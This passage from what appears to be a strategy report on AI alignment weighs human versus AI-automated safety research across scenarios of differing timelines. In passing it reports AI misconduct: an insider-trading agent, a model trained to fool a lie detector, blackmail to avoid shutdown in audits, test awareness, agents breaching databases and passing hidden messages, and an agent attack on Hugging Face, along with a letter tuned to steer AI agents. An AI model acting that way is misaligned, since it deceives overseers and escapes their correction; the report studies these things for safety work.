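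The reply was that companies have much more computing power and might keep most of it for their own research. They might also stop selling their best models once these became too useful for hacking. If progress accelerates, a 90-day delay could mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. July's attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased prototype, gives the pessimists some support. An outsider's unfinished agenda may be worth much less than the same agenda inside a leading company.

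People can also write for the AI systems themselves. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Jason Fantl, 2026) describes a letter meant to stop AI research agents from all choosing the same projects. To tune it, Fantl and his colleagues ran about 5,300 agents, based on six Claude and GPT models, and told them to find a research direction. They put a link to the letter in the agents' search results and tried about 50 versions, checking whether agents became more likely to open the page and follow its procedure. Passing human advice to AI research agents this way takes few resources. But they tuned the letter to get agents to take its advice, and someone with bad advice could do the same.

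### Recognising good work

People will have to judge the quality of the research that AI hands over, which was one of DiGiovanni's reasons for humans to keep doing some of it themselves. The commenter on the MVP proposal applied the same point to training, saying that people who know what progress looks like also know what to reward. Similarly, employers find it easier to hire for a job they know how to do.

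Better methods for judging AI work may come from other industries, which need them too. Carlsmith expects a lot of effort to go into developing them wherever poor evaluation holds back valuable automation. But he also thinks that mistakes may matter less in other fields, so their methods may not be strict enough for alignment, and that broad automation of science may come after much of the time for alignment research has passed.

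A commenter on Carlsmith's essay went further, arguing that capabilities research might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. Companies can ultimately check capabilities research against revenue, or later against the production of chips and electricity, but they can check alignment research only against human judgement, which may be wrong. They can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more powerful, but may not be able to after a failed attempt to align it.

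That contrast is too sharp for much experimental work, since a test can show that a model lied or cheated. It holds better for how a system will behave once it has enough power to ignore its developers, because nobody can safely test this. Experience in judging arguments about such questions could remain useful well into a long window, though more of it is held by people than recorded in published results.

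### Choices made before the advice arrives

Human work can also prevent mistakes that later research can't undo. One example comes from coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In one version, delegates representing each person negotiate in a kind of parliament. The negotiating rules turned out to give extra influence to anyone who values hurting others for its own sake, and most of all to people who want to hurt everyone else as much as possible.

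The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally proposed the rules for a single person who is unsure which ethical theory is right. They cause little trouble in that case, because hardly anyone takes seriously a theory that requires harming the other theories. But among billions of people, some do want to hurt others. The parliamentary version was fairly prominent, but its readers missed this flaw for many years.

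A future AI might find such a flaw in minutes, but only if somebody asks it before acting. Even a coalition of governments that seemed to have all the time it wanted, because it could block every rival AI project, might launch an AI early because an election was coming or because its members expected the coalition to fall apart. If someone had already explained how their preferred goal would end in disaster, some of them might hesitate.

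People also cannot leave the whole choice to an AI assistant. If they ask it to work out what "we" want, they need a way to decide who "we" are and settle disagreements. The assistant may settle these questions itself without anyone noticing, and the choice would then have been made early.

### An agenda planned around AI labour

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the UK charity where DiGiovanni works on s-risks, has chosen projects with this kind of mistake in mind. One of its two research agendas covers safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. This agenda concerns conflict between AI systems rather than alignment in the strict sense, but the same question arises about what to leave to AI.

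For example, two AIs might each commit a successor to demanding 60% of the same thing. If neither can verify the other's commitment in time, both get stuck with incompatible demands. One possible remedy is a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that an AI adopts because it may face threats, and wouldn't otherwise care about. The AI gives in to threats against this goal as readily as to threats against what it really values. The other side can then threaten the surrogate goal and do just as well in the bargaining, but carrying out the threat does much less harm.

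DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, expects that advanced AIs will most likely be better placed than people to implement such arrangements, partly because they will be better at making binding commitments. This would be a good reason to leave the subject to them if they were certain to still have the option, but early decision-makers might make commitments that rule it out. A surrogate goal might also fail unless an AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni thinks both dangers are worse if AI companies pay little attention to the subject, or if AI systems aren't especially good at reasoning about it.

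His April 2026 agenda, *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, divides the work accordingly. Humans would study how people or AIs might lose the option by accident. For example, a developer worried about misalignment might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Allowing surrogate goals when no human is available would preserve the option at little risk. DiGiovanni hopes to turn such cases into a short checklist and an explanation for technical staff at AI companies.

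Another task is to find clear mistakes in how current models reason about these bargains. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes a workflow for possible collaborators and gives his rough sense of what counts as unambiguously bad.

DiGiovanni wants to leave some other questions to future AI assistants because the questions seem less urgent or harder for people to make progress on. One is how an AI's views on decision theory would affect its incentives to take part. First, he is developing a benchmark to show which research tasks an AI can do from start to finish, and where it should check in with a person. He also plans to test ways of working with AI that better models won't quickly make obsolete. In April he found models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of context, but he thought the set of tasks they could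 help with might soon grow quickly. By default he won't give the benchmark to AI companies as a training target, because it might also improve AI's conceptual reasoning in general. Supplying training data to AI researchers can therefore have a drawback that the simple case for it leaves out.

One reader asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves, and what tests on current models could reveal about those AIs. DiGiovanni agrees that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify making a fairly likely outcome more likely. He points out that safety researchers commonly study current AI to prepare for dangerous AI. He admits that clear failures may be rare and that he is uncertain how well the evidence will carry over to more powerful AIs. The case for the agenda therefore depends heavily on the likelihood of an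 early lock-out, which nobody has estimated well. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still asking experts about its 2027 plans and wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed.

### A presumption in favour of waiting

The AI strategy researchers whom Ord was answering presume the opposite, that questions about the later stages of AI should wait unless there is an active reason to study them now. They don't count a field's importance and the small number of people in it as reason enough. They are waiting for research capacity to grow a hundredfold, which they guess will take about five years, or somewhere between 1.5 and 15. Until then they would put off many plans for superintelligence arriving in a world otherwise much like today's.

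They do make exceptions. People need to know roughly when a problem will arise to judge whether it can wait. A quick first attempt at a question is also often worthwhile, in case it was wrong to think the question could wait. The most important exception for alignment is work on foundational concepts. AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones, in which case human concepts, good or bad, would go on shaping AI research for some time. One reader of the proposal was sceptical of this exception, because foundational work seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

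Serial work, in which each step depends on the one before, is another exception. Adding researchers doesn't speed it up much, so there is good reason to start it early if AI labour arrives mainly as a large number of copies. That reason is weaker if each copy also thinks much faster than a person, because at 50 times human speed, five years of uninterrupted thought would take about five weeks.

Faster thinking helps less when research has to wait for things to happen in the world. A commenter on Nesov's essay gave the example of ageing research, which needs data collected over many years, whatever AI can do with it later. In alignment, developers can observe how a model changes during training only while they are training it. If they don't record those changes, later AI researchers may have to repeat an expensive training run.

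The presumption leaves a strong case for doing the work needed to reach an alignment MVP now, because that work can't wait for AI to do it. Further improvements can wait until an MVP can make them. Tests and training data are also worth making now if they help people build or check the first AI researchers. A benchmark for a much later system can usually wait, because trustworthy AI could write it nearer the time.

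Practice in judging research passes too, particularly for conceptual work that experiments can't settle. Preventing irreversible choices passes when it targets a particular decision that somebody may make before good AI advice is available. It is much harder to defend when the decision would come long after the start of a long window. The Center on Long-Term Risk's division of labour mostly fits these conditions, as it assigns the questions about early lock-out to people and leaves many of the others to AI.

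Unfinished agendas have the weakest case as a group. Nesov gives a good reason to write down an important problem, explain why it matters and clear up the main confusions, but the exceptions for foundational concepts and low-effort first attempts would also allow that work. He wants as much progress as possible, yet each further year of detail probably adds less to an AI's instructions than the first clear statement did. A commenter on his essay suggested that researchers should prepare ways to verify an approach and find out whether it could work, so that they can hand it over. Another would postpone engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy, but noted that such projects can also help a research agenda win credibility.

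Much of the work that passes would also be useful with a short window or none. A better test for sabotage, or a warning about a disastrous goal, doesn't need years of later AI research to be useful. By contrast, procedures for dividing research between people and AI assistants could be very valuable in a long window, but people may have little use for them if trustworthy AI researchers never arrive.

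## Whether effort does most good in the most dangerous worlds

In the three-world example, most of the value of present work came from the worlds with the least AI help, but all three worlds were equally dangerous. A world without a window may be close to hopeless, and then even scarce human work would achieve little there. High risk leaves a lot of room for improvement but can also put that improvement out of reach.

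Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this problem with a curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from 2017. In it, a security expert hears about a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods and plans to think about security later. The expert puts the odds against a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, but after this fivefold gain the chance of success would round to 0.0%, as it did before. If the project started with a 15% chance, it could make a lot of sense to try to raise it to 30% or 80%.

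### Why effort counts most near even odds

The logistic curve converts odds into probabilities. If s is the chance of success, the odds are s/(1 − s). Suppose that each doubling of the total research, W, multiplies those odds by the same factor. The logarithm of the odds then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of W:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + b ln W

Here a depends on how hard the problem is, and b on how much research improves the odds. One more unit of research raises the chance of success by

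b × s(1 − s)/W

Dividing by W makes work more valuable where it is scarce, as in the first version of the example. The new factor, s(1 − s), is 0.25 when the chance of success, s, is 50%, about 0.05 when it is 5% or 95%, and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. For example, if doubling the research doubles the odds of success, it raises a 50% chance to 67%, a 1% chance to only 2%, and a 99% chance to only 99.5%.

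Suppose that in the same example the chance of success is 0.9 in the long-window world, 0.5 in the short-window world and 0.05 in the no-window world. The probabilities of the worlds and the amounts of AI labour stay the same, and b is the same in all three.

| World | Value from scarcity alone | Chance of success (s) | s(1 − s) | Value of extra human work | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
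| Long window | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 2% |
| Short window | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0188 | 65% |
| No window | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0095 | 33% |

The no-window share falls from 71% to 33%, and the short-window world now has the most value. But these figures assume that people without a window have a 5% chance of success. The no-window share would be about 69% if that chance were 30%, and about 9% if it were 1%. The no-window world overtakes the short-window one when the chance reaches roughly 10%. So the case for preparing for a missing window depends on a number that nobody has a good estimate of.

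The objection does little to raise the long window's share, which stays at about 2% or less in all of these versions. That share would reach a third only if the chance of success were as low as 1% with a short window and 0.1% with none. Someone who thinks no-window worlds are hopeless therefore has a reason to prepare for a short window, but needs a different argument, such as the residual value of human work, to prepare for a long one.

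### What success without a window would look like

The answer depends on why the window is missing. If a dangerous system arrives abruptly, its developer has to train it safely with whatever methods already exist. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, calls something close to this "one-shotting" alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he describes a way of training that people are confident will work, even though they can't follow everything the model does or reliably check the result. He suspects the strongest evidence for such a method will come from trying it on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Human researchers can do a lot of this testing before the dangerous system arrives. Success would then mean that a well-tested method worked on the developer's first serious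 attempt.

If capable AI exists but nobody can trust it, success might come from test results alarming enough to make developers stop, or from safeguards that get some useful work out of an untrustworthy model. If a company has trustworthy AI but uses all of it to make AI more powerful, human researchers need to offer something the company can adopt without slowing down much during a race. Some of these successes would consist of changing which world we end up in.

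The forum essay *Success without dignity* describes how things could go well with little preparation. It argues that the alignment problem for roughly human-level AI might be easy, trivial or nonexistent, though it might also be extremely hard. If it is easy, developers could align such systems with little effort, and aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The essay claims only that its steps "could work", and it is easy to think of ways they could fail. Its scenario also fits a short window better than a missing one, because it depends on human-level AI that people can use safely.

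### Easy, middling and out of reach

Most of these successes require alignment to be of a certain difficulty. Hubinger uses a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, which goes from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a notoriously hard problem in theoretical computer science. Alignment is at the steam-engine level if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, and Hubinger expects them to manage that. He thinks the Apollo level is still very possible. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could be close.

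Without a window for automating alignment work, extra human work probably makes little difference if the problem is so easy that people would solve it anyway, or so hard that it is beyond human reach. Almost all the value of extra work is in worlds of middling difficulty, so the average chance of success across all no-window worlds can be quite misleading about how much that work helps.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) works out how misleading an average chance of success can be. A campaigner might give a city council bill even odds of passing either because the councillors are undecided or because they will all follow a mayor whose decision the campaigner doesn't know. Lobbying could easily change the result in the first case, but probably not in the second. In the logistic model, the expected value of effort is proportional to the average of s(1 − s), where s is the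 chance of success. This average equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of s, where m is the average of s. For a given m, uncertainty about s therefore always reduces the expected value of effort, which falls to zero if success is either certain or impossible.

Suppose that the 5% chance of success in the no-window world is an average. In 2% of such worlds alignment is so easy that people are certain to succeed, in 6% they have even odds, and in the other 92% they can't succeed. The expected value of extra work in the no-window world then falls by about two thirds, and all of what remains comes from the 6% with even odds. The no-window world's share of the total value falls from 33% to 14%.

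The short-window world may be a similar mixture. If alignment there is certain to succeed in 40% of cases, has even odds in 20% and is impossible in 40%, the average chance of success is still 50%, but extra work loses four fifths of its value. The shares for long, short and no window are then 6%, 52% and 42%. Someone who is equally unsure about the difficulty in every world may therefore keep much the same priorities, but with less hope of making a difference in any of them.

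Forethought applies the model to the chance of a very good future rather than to alignment. On its writer's best guesses, uncertainty reduces the value of effort by about 60%, which the writer considered small given how wide the uncertainty is. The model also assumes that a unit of effort moves the log-odds by the same amount whatever the odds are. In real problems this amount varies enormously, and it may well vary between these worlds. In a panicked company with weeks to act, even excellent research may move the log-odds very little because nobody has time to use it.

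The reason the window is missing is also evidence about how hard alignment is. If it is missing because every capable model turns out to be a schemer, alignment is probably hard, and the chance of success without AI help is lower than average. If it is missing because capable models arrive abruptly, or because a company prefers to spend its AI labour on other things, that is much weaker evidence about difficulty. So the worlds where human work has a decent chance of being enough are more likely to be of the last two kinds.

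### Whether alignment is proving easier than feared

An older forum essay, *Alignment By Default*, gave about a 10% chance that AI would end up aligned if deep learning continued on its current course. Some researchers are now far more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

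Garriga-Alonso sets out his reasons in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*. He thinks models learn what is good and bad from human text, and that further training easily pushes them towards the good. When models misbehave in tests, he often interprets it as an attempt to please. In one experiment, an AI trading agent made an illegal trade on inside information after its managers had stressed how much they were counting on it. When the instructions strongly discouraged such trades, the agent almost never made them. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a model to avoid setting off a lie detector that read its internal activity. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, even though they never updated the detector to stop the model from learning to fool it.

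Probably the best evidence of improvement is in Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved*. He describes automated audits in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, for example by threatening to shut it down, and a third AI judges the result. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Simple fixes were often enough. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at agentic misalignment, which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, the measured rate fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

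Models can behave well because they recognise that they are being tested, which would make such audits misleading. Anthropic found and removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect it was being tested. The finished model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned, so Leike thinks this awareness explains only a small part of the improvement.

But he also says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce. Anthropic worked for much of 2025 on hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria of success, and made little progress. Hubinger agrees that the hard part is mostly still to come. At the start of 2024 he gave three ways in which a model could acquire bad aims and put a probability on each becoming catastrophic:

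- Learning to predict text might produce a misaligned agent by itself. He has lowered this from 5–10% to 1–5%.
- Later training might bring out a bad character that the model learned from text. He gave this 10–15%. Developers have met it several times, but so far only in versions that were easy to detect.
- Training a model to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business profitably, might reward it for acquiring resources and power. He gave this 20–25% and still worries about it most, because developers had done little training of this kind.

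Others think alignment is solvable but doubt it will be solved in time. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, said in December 2025 that safe AI is possible, but that companies won't build it without regulation because they would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going really badly at 25%. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been more aligned, but that alignment hasn't improved fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

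Events since then have made some people less hopeful. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 17.42%, up from 3.38% a year earlier. One reason for the increase is that more intelligent systems still did things they admitted were wrong, such as breaking into databases and sending one another hidden messages, although Robins calls this fairly weak evidence. Garriga-Alonso wrote before the attack on Hugging Face in July. The agents involved weren't trying to take over the world, but their actions are hard to explain as an attempt to please their developer. Still, *Have we already lost?* (2026) concludes that catastrophe is not now both likely and out of the safety community's control.

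The choice between worlds depends partly on which reasons for optimism would still hold without a window. Garriga-Alonso is optimistic partly because he expects progress to stay smooth, with no single new model bringing overwhelming power, which would leave many chances to fail and learn. This expectation makes an abrupt arrival seem unlikely, but it gives no reason for optimism if one happens. Leike's optimism also depends on a window, because it rests partly on building an automated researcher whose work people can still read. The argument from human text should still apply to a sudden jump made with today's methods, though not to one made with some new kind of training in 2045. Forethought likewise thinks that current methods may be unusually safe, and contrasts them with training an AI from scratch to win at a strategy game.

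Moderate optimism makes no-window worlds a better target, but extreme optimism doesn't. If Dalrymple's 5–8% is the whole risk and also holds without a window, the chance of success, s, is 92–95%. At 95%, extra work is worth only as much as at 5%, because people would very probably succeed without it. Averaging the optimists' and pessimists' estimates of s overstates the value of extra work. Someone who thinks s is equally likely to be 95% or 1% has an average of 48%, near the level where extra work is worth most, but the work is worth only about a ninth of what it would be if s were actually 48%.

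Greenblatt's view is more encouraging for people who want to work on the problem. He told Transformer that baseline methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he hoped. He has also written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that strong political will, with international coordination and a lot of safety work, could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%. In terms of the logistic model, he is claiming that b is high. If he is right, effort is worth more in every world where people can still affect the risk, regardless of how a higher b changes the shares.

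### Playing to your outs

A researcher who aims at the middling 6% of no-window worlds is doing roughly what players of the card game Magic: The Gathering call playing to your outs. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will usually lose. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game (the outs) and plan for drawing one, even if that is unlikely. In 2022, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommended this attitude to people working on AI risk.

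The essay was a response to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", which was published on April Fools' Day that year but was largely serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity was very unlikely to survive AI. He suggested that people judge their work by how much it improved the log-odds of survival, which he called dignity. Using this measure removes s(1 − s) from the logistic model and restores the no-window world's 71% share. The measure is useful for comparing projects when the odds of survival are very low, because many small improvements can multiply into a real chance. But it is a poor way to choose between worlds, because a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% counts as much as one from 33% to 50%.

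Yudkowsky also warned people against retreating into "comfortable improbabilities", meaning unlikely worlds where their plans would work. He wanted them to keep "mentally living in the world you think is reality". Such assumptions become dangerous as they accumulate. A researcher might assume that there will be no window, that alignment is of middling difficulty and that the leading company will adopt the results. If each assumption independently has a one-in-five chance of being true, the plan fits fewer than 1% of futures. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying that a person can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea.

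The essay on outs accepts the warning but distinguishes a comfortable assumption from something that has to go right in any successful future. Any workable plan probably needs several things to go right, and it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. Forethought similarly argues that when factors multiply, someone working on one should act as though the others will turn out well. Researchers can therefore ignore worlds where their work couldn't matter, but they still have to estimate honestly how likely the remaining worlds are when comparing them with others.

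Some readers thought the metaphor was dangerous because a Magic player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. People who believe they have found the only out may take reckless steps, perhaps to buy time, and ruin other outs they hadn't noticed. Another reader doubted that the approach would work for a hundred people without shared leadership, who might pursue different outs and get in each other's way. The essay's answer is to spend a lot of time looking for outs before playing to any of them.

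The no-window world of middling difficulty deserves some suspicion because human alignment researchers matter most there, and many of them would find it comfortable to assume they are in it. That doesn't make it unlikely, but they should estimate its probability before thinking about how much good they could do there.

### What a success would be worth

This report has so far assumed that a success is worth the same in every world. Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines does not make this assumption. It multiplies how much an effort reduces the risk of an AI takeover by how good the future would be by default if no takeover happened. The note compares futures in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

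For the second factor, each of the two authors assumed there is no AI takeover and estimated the chances of four things going right over roughly the next century. The first is that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything. The second is that no other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, badly damages civilisation. The third is that enough people with good values have power. The fourth is that society neither settles on bad ideas too early nor fails to reconcile different groups' values. Multiplying the four chances gives a rough value for the future, where 1 is close to the best possible.

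| AI research fully automated by | First author's value | Second author's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two authors' estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because the second author is much more pessimistic about people's values. But both rate 2035 highest. The first puts it 29% above 2027 and 93% above 2045, while the second puts it 54% above 2027 and 58% above 2045. The note rounds the differences from 2027 to 30–50%. The 93% looks too high, because the first author's four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would make the difference about 75%.

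The main problem in the 2027 scenario is that rapid progress could let a few people seize power. The first author puts the chance of a coup in the United States at 22% if the country gains a decisive advantage on that timeline, compared with 10% on the 2035 timeline and 7% on the 2045 one. Authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence in the 2045 scenario, and that is its main problem. The authors have little confidence in these numbers. They had expected longer timelines to look better, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They care more about the general point that the value of success differs between scenarios.

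On these figures, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. Someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point on the later timeline would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the earlier one. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve this, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI arrives soon.

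Funders probably wouldn't pass it, both because they may be able to hire AI researchers on a longer timeline and because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before new organisations have had time to grow and train people. Forethought therefore advises them to focus on timelines closer to 2035. It tentatively points people trying to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover towards 2045, since humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on a longer timeline. These comparisons don't account for how likely each timeline is.

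The method and the arguments about speed apply to windows as well as dates. If AI becomes dangerous abruptly, institutions have little warning and a small group has a better chance of seizing power, so surviving such a world is probably worth less than surviving one with a long window. But China's influence, the growth of the safety field and the number of years in which a war or pandemic could strike first all depend on the date. If AI became dangerous late but abruptly, the safety field would be large and experienced but would have no help from AI. An early, long window would give today's small field a great deal of AI help.

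The adjustment also matters much less when comparing windows than when comparing dates. If a success in the long-window world is worth 50% more than one elsewhere, that world's share in the three-world example rises only from 1.6% to 2.3%. A 50% difference in value is small next to a hundredfold difference in the amount of other work.

Forethought's different advice for researchers and funders also partly applies here. Whether a funder can expect to hire AIs to do research depends on the length of the window rather than the date, so it could be possible in 2028 or impossible in 2045. Money saved to hire them would be very useful in a long window and nearly useless for that purpose without one. Researchers can't save this year's work for later, so they have a stronger reason than funders to prepare for a short or missing window.

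## The case for work that opens or lengthens the window

The three-world example treats the probabilities of the worlds as fixed, but present work can change them. The AI strategy researchers Ord was answering made this point in their reply. They were unsure whether people have more leverage in worlds that get AI help in time or in worlds that don't. But they thought turning the second kind into the first might be an important form of leverage in its own right, and Ord strongly agreed.

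Work can open or lengthen the window because several of the ways to lose it depend partly on what people do. Developers can prepare to use AI labour as soon as it is good enough, slow down while it is useful and still safe, and put more of it towards alignment.

### What moving a world is worth

In the first form of the example, each doubling of total research adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Total research is 1 in the no-window world and 4 in the short-window world, a difference of two doublings, so success is about 20 points more likely with a short window. If a project lowers the probability of no window from 20% to 18% and raises the probability of a short window from 30% to 32%, the overall chance of success rises by 2% of 20 points, or 0.4 points.

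The no-window world has a probability of 20%, so research that helps only there would have to raise the chance of success in that world by 2 percentage points to do as much good. That would take about 15% more human work. The table compares this with some other changes.

| Change | Gain in overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Move 2 points of probability from no window to a short one | 0.4 points |
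| Move 2 points of probability from no window to a long one | 1.3 points |
| 15% more human work, useful only with no window | 0.4 points |
| 15% more human work, useful in every world | 0.6 points |
| Twice as much AI labour in the short-window world | 2.4 points |

Human alignment work up to 2025 totals roughly 2,500 researcher-years by the earlier count, so 15% more would be about 375. A team of ten working for three years would add only 30, or about 1.2%. The team would do more good by trying to open or lengthen the window than by doing research for the no-window world if it could raise the probability of a window, or of a longer one, by more than about a sixth of a percentage point.

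To choose between the two, the team has to estimate how much probability it could move, how much better the outcome would be in the worlds it moved, how likely the no-window world is, and how much its research would help there. The first is the hardest to estimate, because nobody observes how much probability moved, even afterwards.

The benefit of lengthening the window is easy to overstate, because a longer window doesn't make alignment itself easier. In the logistic version of the example, the chance of success was 5% with no window and 50% with a short one. Moving 2 points of probability from no window to a short one would add 0.9 points to the overall chance if the window explained the whole gap. But part of the gap may exist because alignment is harder in worlds where the window is missing. If doubling the research doubles the odds of success, then going from 1 to 4 units of work raises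 a 5% chance only to about 17%, and the move adds about 0.25 points.

### Putting AI to work sooner

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that the way to start early is to separate pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people have designed, while in research automation it also takes over more and more of the research, including the ideas. Hobbhahn thought that AI could already run many safety pipelines in 2025, but was much more sceptical that it could do research on its own.

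A pipeline can take over the work in stages. To produce tests for dangerous behaviour, for example, an AI might first build complicated test environments from instructions written by people. Developers would then give it more expert knowledge through documents, examples or further training. After that, a group of agents could build and improve tests around the clock while people decided which threats to test for. Eventually the agents would choose the threats as well.

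Hobbhahn measures progress in research automation by the size of the project an AI can handle. At first, it can handle well-defined half-hour projects, and its original ideas are mostly useless. When it can handle four-hour projects, some of its ideas are good. At the last stage, it works for months on loosely defined projects and its ideas are as good as a top researcher's. Only this stage resembles an alignment MVP, so pipelines could start using AI labour well before one exists.

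Ideally, a developer could plug a new model into a ready pipeline on the day it finishes training. In one of Hobbhahn's examples, which concerns monitoring, people prepare before the model arrives. They develop ways to detect whether it is deliberately underperforming, tests for whether it would collude with a model it is supposed to watch, and checks for serious misalignment. Once the model passes, the developer can immediately have it look for weaknesses in the safeguards while a trusted model watches it. If a window lasts ten weeks and these preparations take four, a developer who has made them in advance gets ten weeks of work instead of six.

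Developers also need to prepare in a certain order, because they can't rely on other results until they can measure whether a model knows it is being tested.

Hobbhahn also wants researchers to write up large numbers of well-defined projects that AIs could work on in parallel, and to develop hard-to-game measures of progress for sorting thousands of AI proposals. Another goal is to find methods that reliably improve safety as they are given more computing power. He asks what safety method could turn a billion dollars' worth of computing into predictable gains. A company that suddenly had abundant AI labour would need to answer that question quickly.

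Some preparations are slow however much AI labour there is. Physical security and a company's habits can take years to improve. A safety method that needs a large training run also needs the support of the company's leaders, at a time when everyone else wants the same computers. These are good tasks to start now, because a short window wouldn't leave time for them.

Hobbhahn expects almost all of this preparation to become obsolete once AI systems are as good as top human researchers. But it only needs to give safety work a head start of at least a few months, so that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe.

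*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that AI will probably improve continuously and unevenly, with no "buffer" between the first expert AI scientist and the widespread use of agents in high-stakes settings. If so, developers may not recognise that the window has opened until well afterwards. That is a reason to prefer pipelines that already run and improve with every model over plans that start at a milestone, such as pausing to use expert AI researchers once they arrive.

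### Slowing down while AI is useful and still safe

The most direct way to lengthen the window is to slow or pause AI development while it is open. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. If restraint is limited, he thinks a good time to use it is when AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. A one-year pause with 600 human researchers provides 600 researcher-years. With 50,000 AI workers, each as good as a human expert, it could add 50,000 more. An even later pause would mean working with systems that could take over.

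But the amount of restraint available may not be fixed. Carlsmith points out that early efforts can make later ones easier by giving people practice at coordinating and building the necessary institutions. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of developers who race ahead and promise to stop just before it becomes too dangerous.

How long the window lasts could depend mostly on politics. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, and the US government might secure one to three. A leading company acting alone might have a lead of two to nine months to use for this work. With very little support inside the company, a small team would have to do what it could with limited computing power. The window could therefore be long under the first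 plan and very short under the last, even with the same AI systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive publicly calls for restraint (Amodei, 2026). He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

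Amodei had two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was July's attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others could check whether the companies kept their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law hinders such agreements. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026)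 adds proposals for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic has also slowed down a little. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve the next one's alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

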